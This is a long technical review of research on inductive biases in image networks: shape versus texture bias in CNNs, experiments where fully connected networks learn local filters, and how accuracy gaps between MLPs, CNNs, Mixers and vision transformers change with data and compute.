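Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflicting images favour texture. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture, and it often includes parts of the outline of the object it came from. The human results could be biased towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the shapes of the categories.

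*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models (2025)* shows that removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. A higher shape-bias score can therefore come from a change in the test images, with no change in how the network represents shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, rather than putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

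| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is safer because it rests on comparing the same architecture on the same images. The first rests on comparing manipulations of very different strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing the images left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling them in a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have made texture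 look more important.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Both groups found that networks with basic training depend on small-scale detail much more than people do.

The training data influence which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. The satellite result makes sense because fields and housing estates have distinctive surfaces but no standard outline.

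Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot recognise the textures in the conflicting images. Agreement between observers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues also criticise the shape bias score because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

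The replacement test shows shape and texture separately, using 6,000 images from 20 classes that people can recognise easily by shape or by texture. It measures how high the correct class ranks among all of a network's guesses. On this test, the texture preference of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 0.49, almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Among ResNet-50s with different training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at using both features.

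The new test measures how well a network can use each feature when the other is missing. This avoids the problem of unrecognisable pictures, but a network could use each feature equally well on its own and still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The score of 0.49 therefore doesn't refute the original claim about which feature networks follow in a conflict.

Architecture still seems to matter on the new test. Kim and colleagues report that Swin and CMT, two transformers designed to combine local details into larger structures, respond more strongly to shape than the standard vision transformer does. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation (2026)* changes the architecture to increase shape bias by spacing out the values that each max-pooling window compares.

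EfficientNet's result also suggests that some architectures still depend on local shape even with better training. But Burgert and colleagues used ready-made versions of most networks, which differ in both architecture and training recipe. They note that nobody has yet systematically measured how much each contributes.

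## Can a fully connected network learn convolution from data?

An MLP can represent any convolution, but it does not learn one from ordinary training on photographs. Researchers have tried to change this by choosing different starting weights, forcing most weights to zero, and designing images whose statistics favour small filters. All three can give an MLP locality. Weight sharing is harder to obtain, and training from a random start has come closest to it on synthetic images.

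### Turning a CNN into an MLP

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 and then removed its constraints. The CNN had three convolutional layers with 64 filters each. At several points during its 150 passes through the training images, they saved a copy and replaced each convolution with the fully connected layer that computes exactly the same outputs. The weight matrix of such a layer contains the filter once for every position, and zeros elsewhere. They then trained each copy for another 100 passes, with all the weights free to change, including the zeros.

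The CNN reached about 72% accuracy on new images. A fully connected network of the same size, trained from the usual random initialisation, reached 57.5% (the paper also gives about 55%). Both this network and the converted copies kept the CNN's max-pooling layers, so none of them is a pure MLP.

The copy made before the CNN began training reached 62.5%. Its filters were still random, so its five-point advantage came entirely from starting with small filters repeated across the image. The experiment does not separate the effects of filter size and repetition. Copies made after about 20 passes were the most accurate and beat the CNN itself, while copies made near the end of training only matched it. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional constraints help mainly early in training, when they steer the network away from solutions that generalise badly.

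The copies' win over the CNN may be partly due to their learning rate, which was 0.01, while the CNN's stayed at 0.1. Lowering the learning rate often improves accuracy by itself, and the comparison did not include a CNN that switched to the lower rate after 20 passes. However, some copies also beat their CNN in an experiment with the Adam optimiser and in another with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes.

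The converted networks stayed close to their starting point. To measure the drift, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the length of the vector of non-local weights, which started at zero, by the length of the vector of all weights. This ratio never exceeded 8%, and it was smaller for networks converted later. It was about 97% in the randomly initialised network, but most of that came from the starting weights, which are mainly non-local, rather than from training. The copies of each filter also hardly changed, so weight sharing was almost fully preserved.

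The few changes that did occur gave the non-local weights faint silhouettes of objects, which act as templates for the whole image. These templates classified images badly on their own but raised accuracy when combined with the local filters. The weights of an ordinary MLP trained on the same photographs developed only a vague texture.

### A training rule that removes weights

Copying a CNN's weights into an MLP shows that good solutions exist, but a person has still supplied the convolution. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, instead started from random weights and used a rule called β-LASSO to push most of them to zero. Each step has two parts:

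1. θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ sign(θ))
2. Set every weight with |θ| < βλ to zero.

Here L is the training loss, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of an L1 penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁵, the pull is only 10⁻⁶ per step. With β = 50, the second part sets every weight with magnitude below 0.0005 to zero. A removed weight returns only if a single later step moves it past that threshold, so weights that are rarely useful in training stay at zero.

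Neyshabur compared a shallow CNN with versions whose first layer was locally or fully connected. The CNN had one layer of 9 by 9 filters followed by two fully connected layers, with no pooling. The fully connected version had about 256 million weights. The table gives accuracy on new images after 4,000 passes through the training data. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| First layer and training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
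|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional, SGD | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Locally connected, SGD | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Fully connected, SGD | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO raised the fully connected network's accuracy by 6.6 points to about 85.2%, closing most of the gap to the locally connected version. The penalty alone (β = 0) reached 82.5%, so the threshold contributed about 2.7 points of the gain. β-LASSO's accuracy was about equal to that of the best CNNs in 2013, but below the 89.8% of an eight-layer CNN.

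The first-layer filters of the MLP trained with SGD covered the whole image, although neighbouring weights tended to be similar. With β-LASSO, each filter kept only a few weights in one small region. Within that region it often skipped pixels, probably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information and a sparse sample covers a wider area with the same number of weights. The β-LASSO network's first layer had fewer non-zero weights than its locally connected counterpart.

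β-LASSO does not use the distance between pixels. An L1 penalty breaks the symmetry under rotations of the input space, as Ng showed, but keeps the symmetry under permutations. β-LASSO would therefore perform just as well if the pixels of every training and test image were shuffled in the same way. It favours filters that depend on few pixels, and in photographs the most useful small sets of pixels happen to be neighbours.

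However, Neyshabur trained on altered copies of the photographs, and standard alterations such as shifting or rotating an image require knowing where each pixel belongs. Someone who had only photographs with shuffled pixels could not make these copies, so some of the information about the pixel grid may have come from this augmentation.

### Pruning an MLP

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, avoided this problem by using no augmentation. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a version called ImageNet32. Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, repeats a simple cycle:

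1. Train the network.
2. Permanently remove the 30% of remaining weights in each hidden layer that are closest to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights to the values they had early in the first round of training, and start again.

After 13 rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, and accuracy on new images had risen from less than 9% to more than 12%. Both figures are low, but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among the task's 1,000 classes.

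The surviving connections were strongly local. Random pruning of the first layer would have left each hidden unit with about 31 of its 3,072 inputs, scattered over the image. In the pruned network, some units kept many more, mostly in compact patches or short lines, with positive and negative weights side by side. Such units respond to edges and patches of colour, much like the first-layer filters of a trained CNN. Removing the units with the most connections damaged accuracy far more than removing those with the fewest, so much of the network's accuracy depended on these local filters.

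Local filters appeared only when the network had enough data and a meaningful task. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set, down to 2% of the 1.3 million images, pruning stopped improving accuracy and the surviving connections began to look random. They also merged the 1,000 classes into ten, either by meaning ("dog", "device") or arbitrarily. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes and developed local filters. On the arbitrary classes, it trained on the same photographs but reached only 13%, barely above chance, and developed no local filters. At least for this method, then, the network must be learning something that generalises from the images for local filters to develop.

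### Why sharp edges matter

Both of these methods remove weights, but local filters can also form without this. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) obtained them by designing the images and training with plain SGD, with no pruning or penalty.

Their images start as smooth Gaussian noise z, in which nearby pixels have similar values and the statistics are the same at every position. Each pixel then becomes

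x = ψ(gz)/Z(g)

where ψ is an S-shaped function, g is a gain and Z(g) keeps the variance of the pixels at 1. A small gain leaves the noise almost Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of two values, which creates patches with sharp edges. The two classes differ only in the typical size of the patches, which is twice as large in one as in the other.

An MLP with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish the classes with more than 98% accuracy. About half of its units developed filters confined to a small part of the image, and these detected the larger patches. The others developed wave patterns that covered the whole image. To measure how concentrated a filter w is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the ratio

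Σw_i⁴ / (Σw_i²)²

which is 1 for a filter with a single non-zero weight and 1/784, or about 0.001, for one spread evenly over their 28 by 28 images. It rose during training for the local filters and stayed close to zero for the rest.

The control used Gaussian images with the same covariance as the images with edges. These images were just as translation-invariant, and every pair of pixels was just as strongly correlated, but they looked blurred. The same network did almost as well on them, but each of its filters was a combination of waves spread over the image. Translation invariance and local correlations are therefore not enough to produce local filters.

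The symmetry of MLP training explains this. A pattern confined to one place is a sum of many waves whose crests line up there. In translation-invariant Gaussian images, each wave has a typical strength, but its crests fall at random places, independently of the other waves. Shifting each wave by its own fixed amount is a rotation of the space of images, and it leaves the statistics of both classes unchanged. An orthogonally equivariant learner, such as this MLP, must then be as likely to learn a given filter as any version of it with the waves shifted. Nearly all the shifted versions of a local filter are spread across the image, so the MLP is unlikely to learn a local one. Images with edges lack this symmetry, because the waves that form an edge have to line up.

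Ingrosso and Goldt traced the effect to the fourth-order cumulant, which measures dependence among four pixels beyond their pairwise correlations and is zero for Gaussian images. When they removed this cumulant from the training equation for a simplified model with one neuron, local filters disappeared. The cumulant also takes effect late in training. In a small network, the error at first followed the same curve as for Gaussian images and diverged only as the filters became local.

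Only some departures from Gaussian statistics have this effect. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for the early training of a single ReLU neuron on a similar task. In this equation, a term φ(a) pushes each weight up or down, where a is the correlation between that weight's pixel and the neuron's weighted sum. For Gaussian pixels, φ(a) is about 0.80a, so the push is proportional to the correlation. If every pixel is +1 or −1, φ(0.1) is still 0.08, but φ(0.9) is 0.96 instead of 0.72. The pixels most correlated with the weighted sum then gain extra weight, and the filter contracts around them.

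Whether φ boosts strong correlations depends on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, a measure of how often extreme values occur. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for pixels that are always +1 or −1. Lufkin and colleagues found that local filters form only when the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative. They also predicted that elliptical distributions, such as Gaussian noise with a random contrast for each image, would not produce local filters, however far from Gaussian they are. Simulations with many neurons confirmed this. The argument about moving waves leads to the same conclusion, because changing an image's contrast does not line up its waves.

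### Gaussian copies of photographs

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, applied the Gaussian control to photographs. They created a version of ImageNet32 with the same mean and covariance but no higher-order structure, then trained and pruned an MLP on it. The surviving connections were diffuse, whereas the same procedure on the real photographs produced local filters, so pruning alone doesn't create locality. The control may not fully isolate the role of edges, because the Gaussian images could also be harder to classify, and Pellegrini and Biroli saw no local filters when a network had little to learn.

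Redman and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each hidden unit's weighted sum over many photographs to find out what pruning contributes. Kurtosis rose almost steadily with each round of pruning. Removing the same number of weights all at once raised it less and left noisier filters, and removing weights at random did not raise it significantly.

They then calculated how removing a single weight would change the kurtosis. On average, removing the weights pruned in a given round made the distribution less Gaussian at that point, while removing weights that survived until later rounds would have made it more Gaussian. For example, removing the weights pruned in the eighth round would have made the distribution more Gaussian in every earlier round. This is surprising because pruning selects weights only by their size, and they found no strong link between a weight's size and its effect on kurtosis.

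Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which less Gaussian responses lead to more local filters, which in turn make the responses less Gaussian. The measurements fit this idea but do not prove it, since nobody changed the kurtosis of the responses directly to see whether locality followed. Redman and colleagues suggest choosing which weights to prune by their effect on kurtosis, which would be a more direct test.

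They also note a tension with Lufkin and colleagues, because the kurtosis in their pruned networks was above the Gaussian value, not below it. But they measured the responses of hidden units, while Lufkin and colleagues' condition concerns the values of individual pixels. An edge detector responds weakly to most photographs and strongly to a few, so its responses have high kurtosis whatever the distribution of the pixels. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the theory covers a single neuron on idealised images and does not yet explain what happens on photographs.

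### Repeated filters and shared weights

An MLP cannot strictly share weights, because each of its filters has its own. At best, training can make the filters at different positions similar.

β-LASSO produced locality only. Neyshabur deliberately left weight sharing aside, partly because of a theoretical bound in which the gap between training and test error depends on how many bits it takes to describe the network. Equal weights shorten the description only if there is a short way to say which ones are equal. "The same filter at every position" is short, but an arbitrary list of equal weights can take as many bits as it saves. Simply encouraging weights to have similar values would therefore not be expected to help.

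Weight sharing added little accuracy in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, replacing a fully connected first layer with a locally connected one raised accuracy by 7.2 points under SGD, and adding weight sharing raised it by another 1.2. The training set was small, but the networks made thousands of passes over altered copies of the images, so the same feature could appear many times at each position. This probably reduced the advantage of sharing.

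The pruned MLPs came slightly closer to convolution. Pellegrini and Biroli found similar filters in different parts of the image, which they call partial translational invariance, but they say their method cannot reproduce weight sharing. The filters also reflected how the photographs were composed, with more connections near the centre and the edges of the frame.

Only Ingrosso and Goldt report that an MLP learned both properties of convolution, local filters and a shared filter shape across positions, from a random start. When they compared the filters regardless of position, the filters fell into two groups, local and wave-like. The local filters had nearly the same shape, and with about as many hidden units as pixels, their centres covered the whole image. They also closely resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same task. LeCun and colleagues had predicted in 1998 that this would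 happen, and that it would require many training examples.

Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million training images of 20 by 20 pixels, or 100,000 images per pixel, in the experiment that showed the tiling. The network learned something like a convolutional layer, but each repeated filter kept its own weights, so the network did not need fewer training examples, as it would have with weight sharing. Mori and Weber derived that, when positions are uncorrelated, weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of positions.

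### Learning the starting weights

The converted CNNs had an advantage before any training because of their starting weights. An automatic procedure might be able to find equally good starting weights for an MLP, and *Training the Untrainable* (2024) gives a reason to think so. It describes a method in which a second network guides an MLP by making their internal representations more alike. The guidance kept the MLP from immediately overfitting on object recognition, and the paper reports evidence that better initial weights for MLPs probably exist.

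Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, searched for such weights directly. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For each task, the network takes one step from its initial weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

L_train is the loss on the task's few training examples, and α contains a separate step size for every weight. The procedure then adjusts θ and α to reduce the loss of θ′ on other examples of the same task. Because it can set some step sizes close to zero, it controls which weights can change as well as their initial values. Any improvement is not due to the initial weights alone.

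The researchers meta-trained 430 MLPs, CNNs, transformers and LSTMs, which read an image as a sequence of patches. In the easiest task, the models saw pictures of objects of varying colour, shape, size and pattern, and had to infer a rule such as "red and striped". With five examples and random initial weights, the CNN scored 71.7% and the MLP 63.5%, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. After meta-training, the gap was 1.9 points with five examples and 0.6 with 15.

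A harder task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The models had to distinguish 20 new characters after training on five examples of each, so random guessing would score 5%. The table shows accuracy after 200 training steps from random weights and after one step from meta-trained weights.

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets |
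|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-training cut the CNN's lead over the MLP from 45 points to 20, and the meta-trained MLP slightly outperformed a CNN that started from random weights. But the MLP lost much more accuracy than the CNN when meta-training used only ancient alphabets. The MLP scored 75.3% after meta-training on just five European alphabets, so the smaller number of alphabets does not explain its loss. Convolution evidently supplied something that the other networks did not learn from the ancient alphabets.

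Bencomo and colleagues compared accuracies and did not examine whether the MLPs had developed local or repeated filters. Their results therefore show that an MLP can acquire some of the advantages of a CNN on a family of related tasks, but they do not show that it does so by learning something like convolution. Their MLPs were also small, with at most 64 units in each hidden layer.

The last task shows how narrow these acquired advantages can be. The models received pictures of numbers and had to predict the remainder after division by an unknown modulus, using noisy examples. After meta-training on moduli from 1 to 20, with 100 examples per task, the MLP's mean squared error was 0.09 on those moduli and the CNN's was 0.13. On moduli from 21 to 40, the errors were 53.9 and 55.0. Ten ordinary training steps from random initial weights gave lower errors, 31.1 for the MLP and 29.2 for the CNN.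 Plots of a meta-trained LSTM's predictions show that it still fit curves like those of the old moduli, although the examples clearly indicated a different modulus.

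## How the gap on photographs changes with more data

On photographs, the accuracy gap between CNNs and MLPs widens as the training set grows from 5,000 to 50,000 images. With millions of images, an MLP can come close to a CNN on easy tasks, but it stays far behind on hard ones. Networks with only part of a CNN's built-in structure catch up with CNNs somewhere between ten million and a hundred million images.

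### Training on 5,000 to 50,000 photographs

In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained an MLP with three hidden layers, an AlexNet and five ResNets on training sets of several sizes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each smaller set was part of the larger ones. Every network trained for 100 passes with Adam, without augmentation, weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The table gives test accuracy.

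| Training images | MLP, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MLP, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 43.3% | 64.0% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 73.8% | 19.1% | 34.5% |
| 20,000 | 50.6% | 79.5% | 21.8% | 46.0% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 82.4% | 24.0% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 | 54.7% | 85.6% | 26.5% | 60.0% |

The gap between ResNet-18 and the MLP grew with more training data, from 21 to 31 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 12 to 34 on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, ResNet-18 did better with 5,000 photographs than the MLP did with 50,000. The MLP fit the full training sets well, with more than 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on CIFAR-100, so its problem was generalisation.

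Increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images cut ResNet-18's error from 36% to 14%, but the MLP's only from 57% to 45%. If each further tenfold increase cut the MLP's error by the same proportion, it would need about 500,000 images to match ResNet-18 trained on 5,000, and about six billion to match ResNet-18 trained on 50,000. The second figure is too distant an extrapolation to take literally, but it shows how slowly this MLP was improving.

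Zhouluo ran each setting with a single random seed and reported the best test accuracy from any of the 100 passes, which slightly overstates every network's accuracy. Two of the paper's tables include the same CIFAR-10 set-up, and the scores differ by 0.5 points for the MLP and 1.2 for ResNet-18. Noise of that size can't explain a gap of 20 or 30 points, but it could reverse the order of the ResNets, which often scored within a point of one another.

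A bigger limitation is that the networks differ in more than convolution. ResNet-18 also has residual connections and batch normalisation, and it uses five times as many parameters as the MLP and about 270 times as many operations per image. AlexNet, which has no residual connections, had a smaller lead over the MLP than ResNet-18 did. Its lead on CIFAR-10 grew from 12 to 22 points with more data, but on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 images, or about 50 per class, it was less than one point. So convolution doesn't guarantee a large advantage when data are very scarce.

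Zhouluo also added wavelet features, which describe fine detail around each position, to the input. This raised the MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 61.2% but lowered ResNet-18's from 86.8% to 85.0%, as one would expect if the MLP had trouble learning local features that ResNet-18 already extracts. Erkek and colleagues, who ran the other 2026 experiment on CIFAR-10, describe an MLP but don't report its accuracy.

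### What it means for a gap to close

The accuracy gap between two networks must shrink as both approach 100%, even if one always needs far more data. Suppose the error of each network is a/n^β, where n is the number of training images, β = 0.35 for both, and a is twice as large for the MLP. At first the MLP's error might be 40% and the CNN's 20%, a gap of 20 points. With enough data the errors fall to 4% and 2%, a gap of two points. But the MLP still needs about seven times as many images as the CNN (2^(1/0.35)) to reach any given error.

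If β differs between the networks, this factor changes with the amount of data, as it seems to in Zhouluo's experiment. The gap in compute may differ from this factor, because a network that needs more images may do less arithmetic on each one.

### MLPs trained on 12 million photographs

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested how far scale can make up for MLPs' lack of image-specific bias. Their best MLPs had residual connections but no patches, convolutions or pooling. The researchers shrank larger photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and augmented the data with random flips, random crops and MixUp, which blends pairs of images.

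Some networks trained only on the target data set ("from scratch"). Others trained first on ImageNet-21k ("pre-training") and then briefly on the target data set ("fine-tuning"). After cleaning, ImageNet-21k had about 12 million images in 11,000 classes. The smaller MLP had 74 million parameters and the larger one 124 million.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
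| Smaller MLP from scratch, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Smaller MLP from scratch, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Smaller MLP pre-trained, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Smaller MLP pre-trained, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Larger MLP pre-trained, augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18 from scratch, augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

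The larger MLP slightly outperformed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it had been pre-trained on 12 million extra photographs, about 240 times the size of either training set. This supports Bachmann and colleagues' conclusion that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias, at least on these tasks. It doesn't show that the two architectures become equally good when trained on the same data. On ImageNet, the pre-trained MLP was still 26 points behind.

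One reason may be that objects in ImageNet photographs are often off-centre. When Bachmann and colleagues averaged the larger MLP's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image, its accuracy rose by 8 points on ImageNet but only by about 1 on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred. Averaging over crops gives the MLP some of the tolerance to position that a CNN gets from weight sharing and pooling. The low resolution is probably another reason.

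Augmentation mattered more than the number of photographs. On CIFAR-10, an MLP pre-trained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse than one trained from scratch on 50,000 images with it. A flipped or cropped copy with the same label teaches the network that flipping or cropping doesn't change the label. The copies also add information about the pixel grid, as in Neyshabur's experiments. Training with them is no longer orthogonally equivariant, so the lower bounds of Li and colleagues no longer apply. Augmentation also made the first-layer filters more local. Without it, they were largely unstructured even after training on 12 million photographs.

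### Cheap arithmetic, expensive data

The experiments took little compute. One pass of the larger MLP through ImageNet-21k took about 450 seconds on a single graphics card, so 800 passes take about 100 hours. An MLP does little arithmetic per image because it uses each weight only once. Bachmann and colleagues count 67 million operations for an MLP with 67 million parameters to classify an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and 13 billion for a ResNet-152 with 60 million parameters. The MLP could process almost 200 times as many images with the same amount of arithmetic, so it can need many more examples and still use little compute.

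The MLPs' test error on new tasks fell as a power of the compute spent on pre-training. When the number of images was the bottleneck, the error on CIFAR-100 fell roughly as n^(−0.35). For a given amount of compute C, the best number of parameters and the best number of examples grew as

parameters ∝ C^0.35, examples ∝ C^0.65

Bachmann and colleagues estimate that an MLP given 100 times the compute should have about 5 times as many parameters and train on about 20 times as many images. An earlier, widely used rule for transformers trained on text is to increase parameters and training data by a factor of 10 each. Bachmann and colleagues take the difference as further evidence that the MLP has a weak inductive bias and needs more examples to make up for it. They fixed the number of passes over the data at 50 for this estimate and had at most 12 million images, so the rule may not hold for much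 larger data sets.

### MLP-Mixer and the vision transformer

Two architectures from 2020 and 2021 lie between the MLP and the CNN. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, described a network without convolutions or attention. It works as follows:

1. Cut the image into patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and apply the same linear map to each patch to get a list of features.
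2. For each feature, use a small MLP to combine its values across all patches.
3. For each patch, use a second small MLP to combine its features, with the same weights for every patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each layer, then average over the patches and classify.

Despite its name, MLP-Mixer differs substantially from a plain MLP because its first step is local, and its first and third steps share weights across positions. Tolstikhin and colleagues describe it as a very special kind of CNN.

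The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, also applies the same weights to every patch. It replaces the second step with self-attention, which calculates from the image how much information each patch should take from every other patch. The network starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours. It learns this from data, and after training, nearby patches tend to have similar position codes.

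A shuffling test gives some idea of how much image-specific bias the Mixer retains. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer and a ResNet-50 on shuffled images from JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million labelled photographs. In one version, they rearranged the patches, and the pixels within each patch, in the same way for every image. This made no difference to the Mixer but considerably hurt the ResNet. In another, they applied the same shuffle to every image but mixed pixels across the whole image. Accuracy fell by about 45% for the Mixer and 75% for the ResNet, while a plain MLP would be unaffected.

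The next table compares accuracy on ImageNet after training on collections of different sizes.

| Training images | Plain MLP | MLP-Mixer | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet only, 1.3 million | 31.7% | 76.4% | 79.7% | about 76% |
| ImageNet-21k, 12–14 million | 43.3% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | not tested | 87.9% | 88.6% | 87.5% |

The networks differ in size, and all but the MLP used images of at least 224 by 224 pixels, so small differences mean little. But the plain MLP is about 40 points behind the Mixer in both rows where it appears. Much of that gap is probably due to the Mixer's patches and shared weights, though the MLP's lower resolution must account for some of it. The success of the Mixer and the vision transformer is therefore weak evidence that a network needs no image-specific bias.

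Dosovitskiy and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training networks on random subsets of JFT-300M with the same settings throughout. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features, using a few labelled ImageNet photographs, and measured its accuracy. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 with similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred with a larger transformer and a larger ResNet. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five tasks.

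Tolstikhin and colleagues repeated the subset experiment with Mixers, keeping the number of training steps fixed. On the smallest subset, all the Mixers overfitted badly, more than the ResNet did. With more data, the larger Mixers improved faster, while the ResNet levelled off. These results suggest that convolution helps with small data sets but hurts with very large ones.

### Modern convolutional networks with billions of images

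The ResNets in those comparisons were based on a 2015 design, so their limits may not be limits of convolution itself. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network with an updated design, could compete with the leading vision transformers of the time.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) worked at a much larger scale in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained NFNets, which are convolutional networks without normalisation layers, on the roughly four billion labelled images in JFT-4B, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared the results with published figures for vision transformers trained on a similar collection of three billion images.

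| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training, core hours on TPU-v4 chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Additional augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The best published result for an NFNet without extra data was 86.8%, so the convolutional network still gained from scale. Its error on held-out JFT images fell as a power of compute, and the best model size and number of passes over the training data grew at about the same rate as compute increased.

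The convolutional constraints therefore did no visible harm even with four billion images, at least on ImageNet. All four networks score within 0.3 points of one another there, but the test has little room left for improvement. The comparison of training times is rougher, because Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' times on TPU-v4 chips, for which NFNets had been optimised, and they note that NFNets run less well on other hardware.

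Comparisons from the past year don't agree on a winner:

- *nnFoundation* (2026) covers three-dimensional medical scans, with 630,000 scans for pre-training in its first experiments. Larger transformers did much better than smaller ones, but enlarging the CNN from 102 to 696 million parameters brought no consistent benefit. The CNNs and transformers had complementary strengths on local and global tasks.
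- In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), which is about detecting changes in satellite images, pre-trained ConvNeXt networks beat vision transformers, even ones that had pre-trained on satellite images. Here the largest CNN was also the best.
- *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) reports that convolutional networks learned faster than vision transformers on images of porous material, and that enlarging the transformers brought diminishing returns.

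These results probably depend on the task and the pre-training method as much as on the architecture. None of these comparisons of CNNs with transformers includes a plain MLP, so they don't show whether a network with no image-specific structure would catch up. Bachmann and colleagues left training on much larger datasets to future work.

### Can augmentation replace built-in symmetry?

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether augmentation can fully replace built-in symmetry, using a physics problem instead of photographs. Their networks predicted how rigid objects move and collide. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, doesn't change the laws of motion, so the symmetry is exact. They compared a transformer with this symmetry built in to one without it.

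With few training examples, the equivariant transformer did much better. Augmentation removed its advantage when the ordinary transformer could train for thousands of passes, with freshly transformed copies each time. But when every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer was still ahead. Over budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, its error was lower by a factor of about two:

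ordinary transformer: loss = 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14/C^0.236

The difference between the two exponents is within the uncertainty of the fit. These formulas imply that the ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at 10^18 operations. So in this experiment augmentation closed the gap in the number of examples needed, but not in compute.

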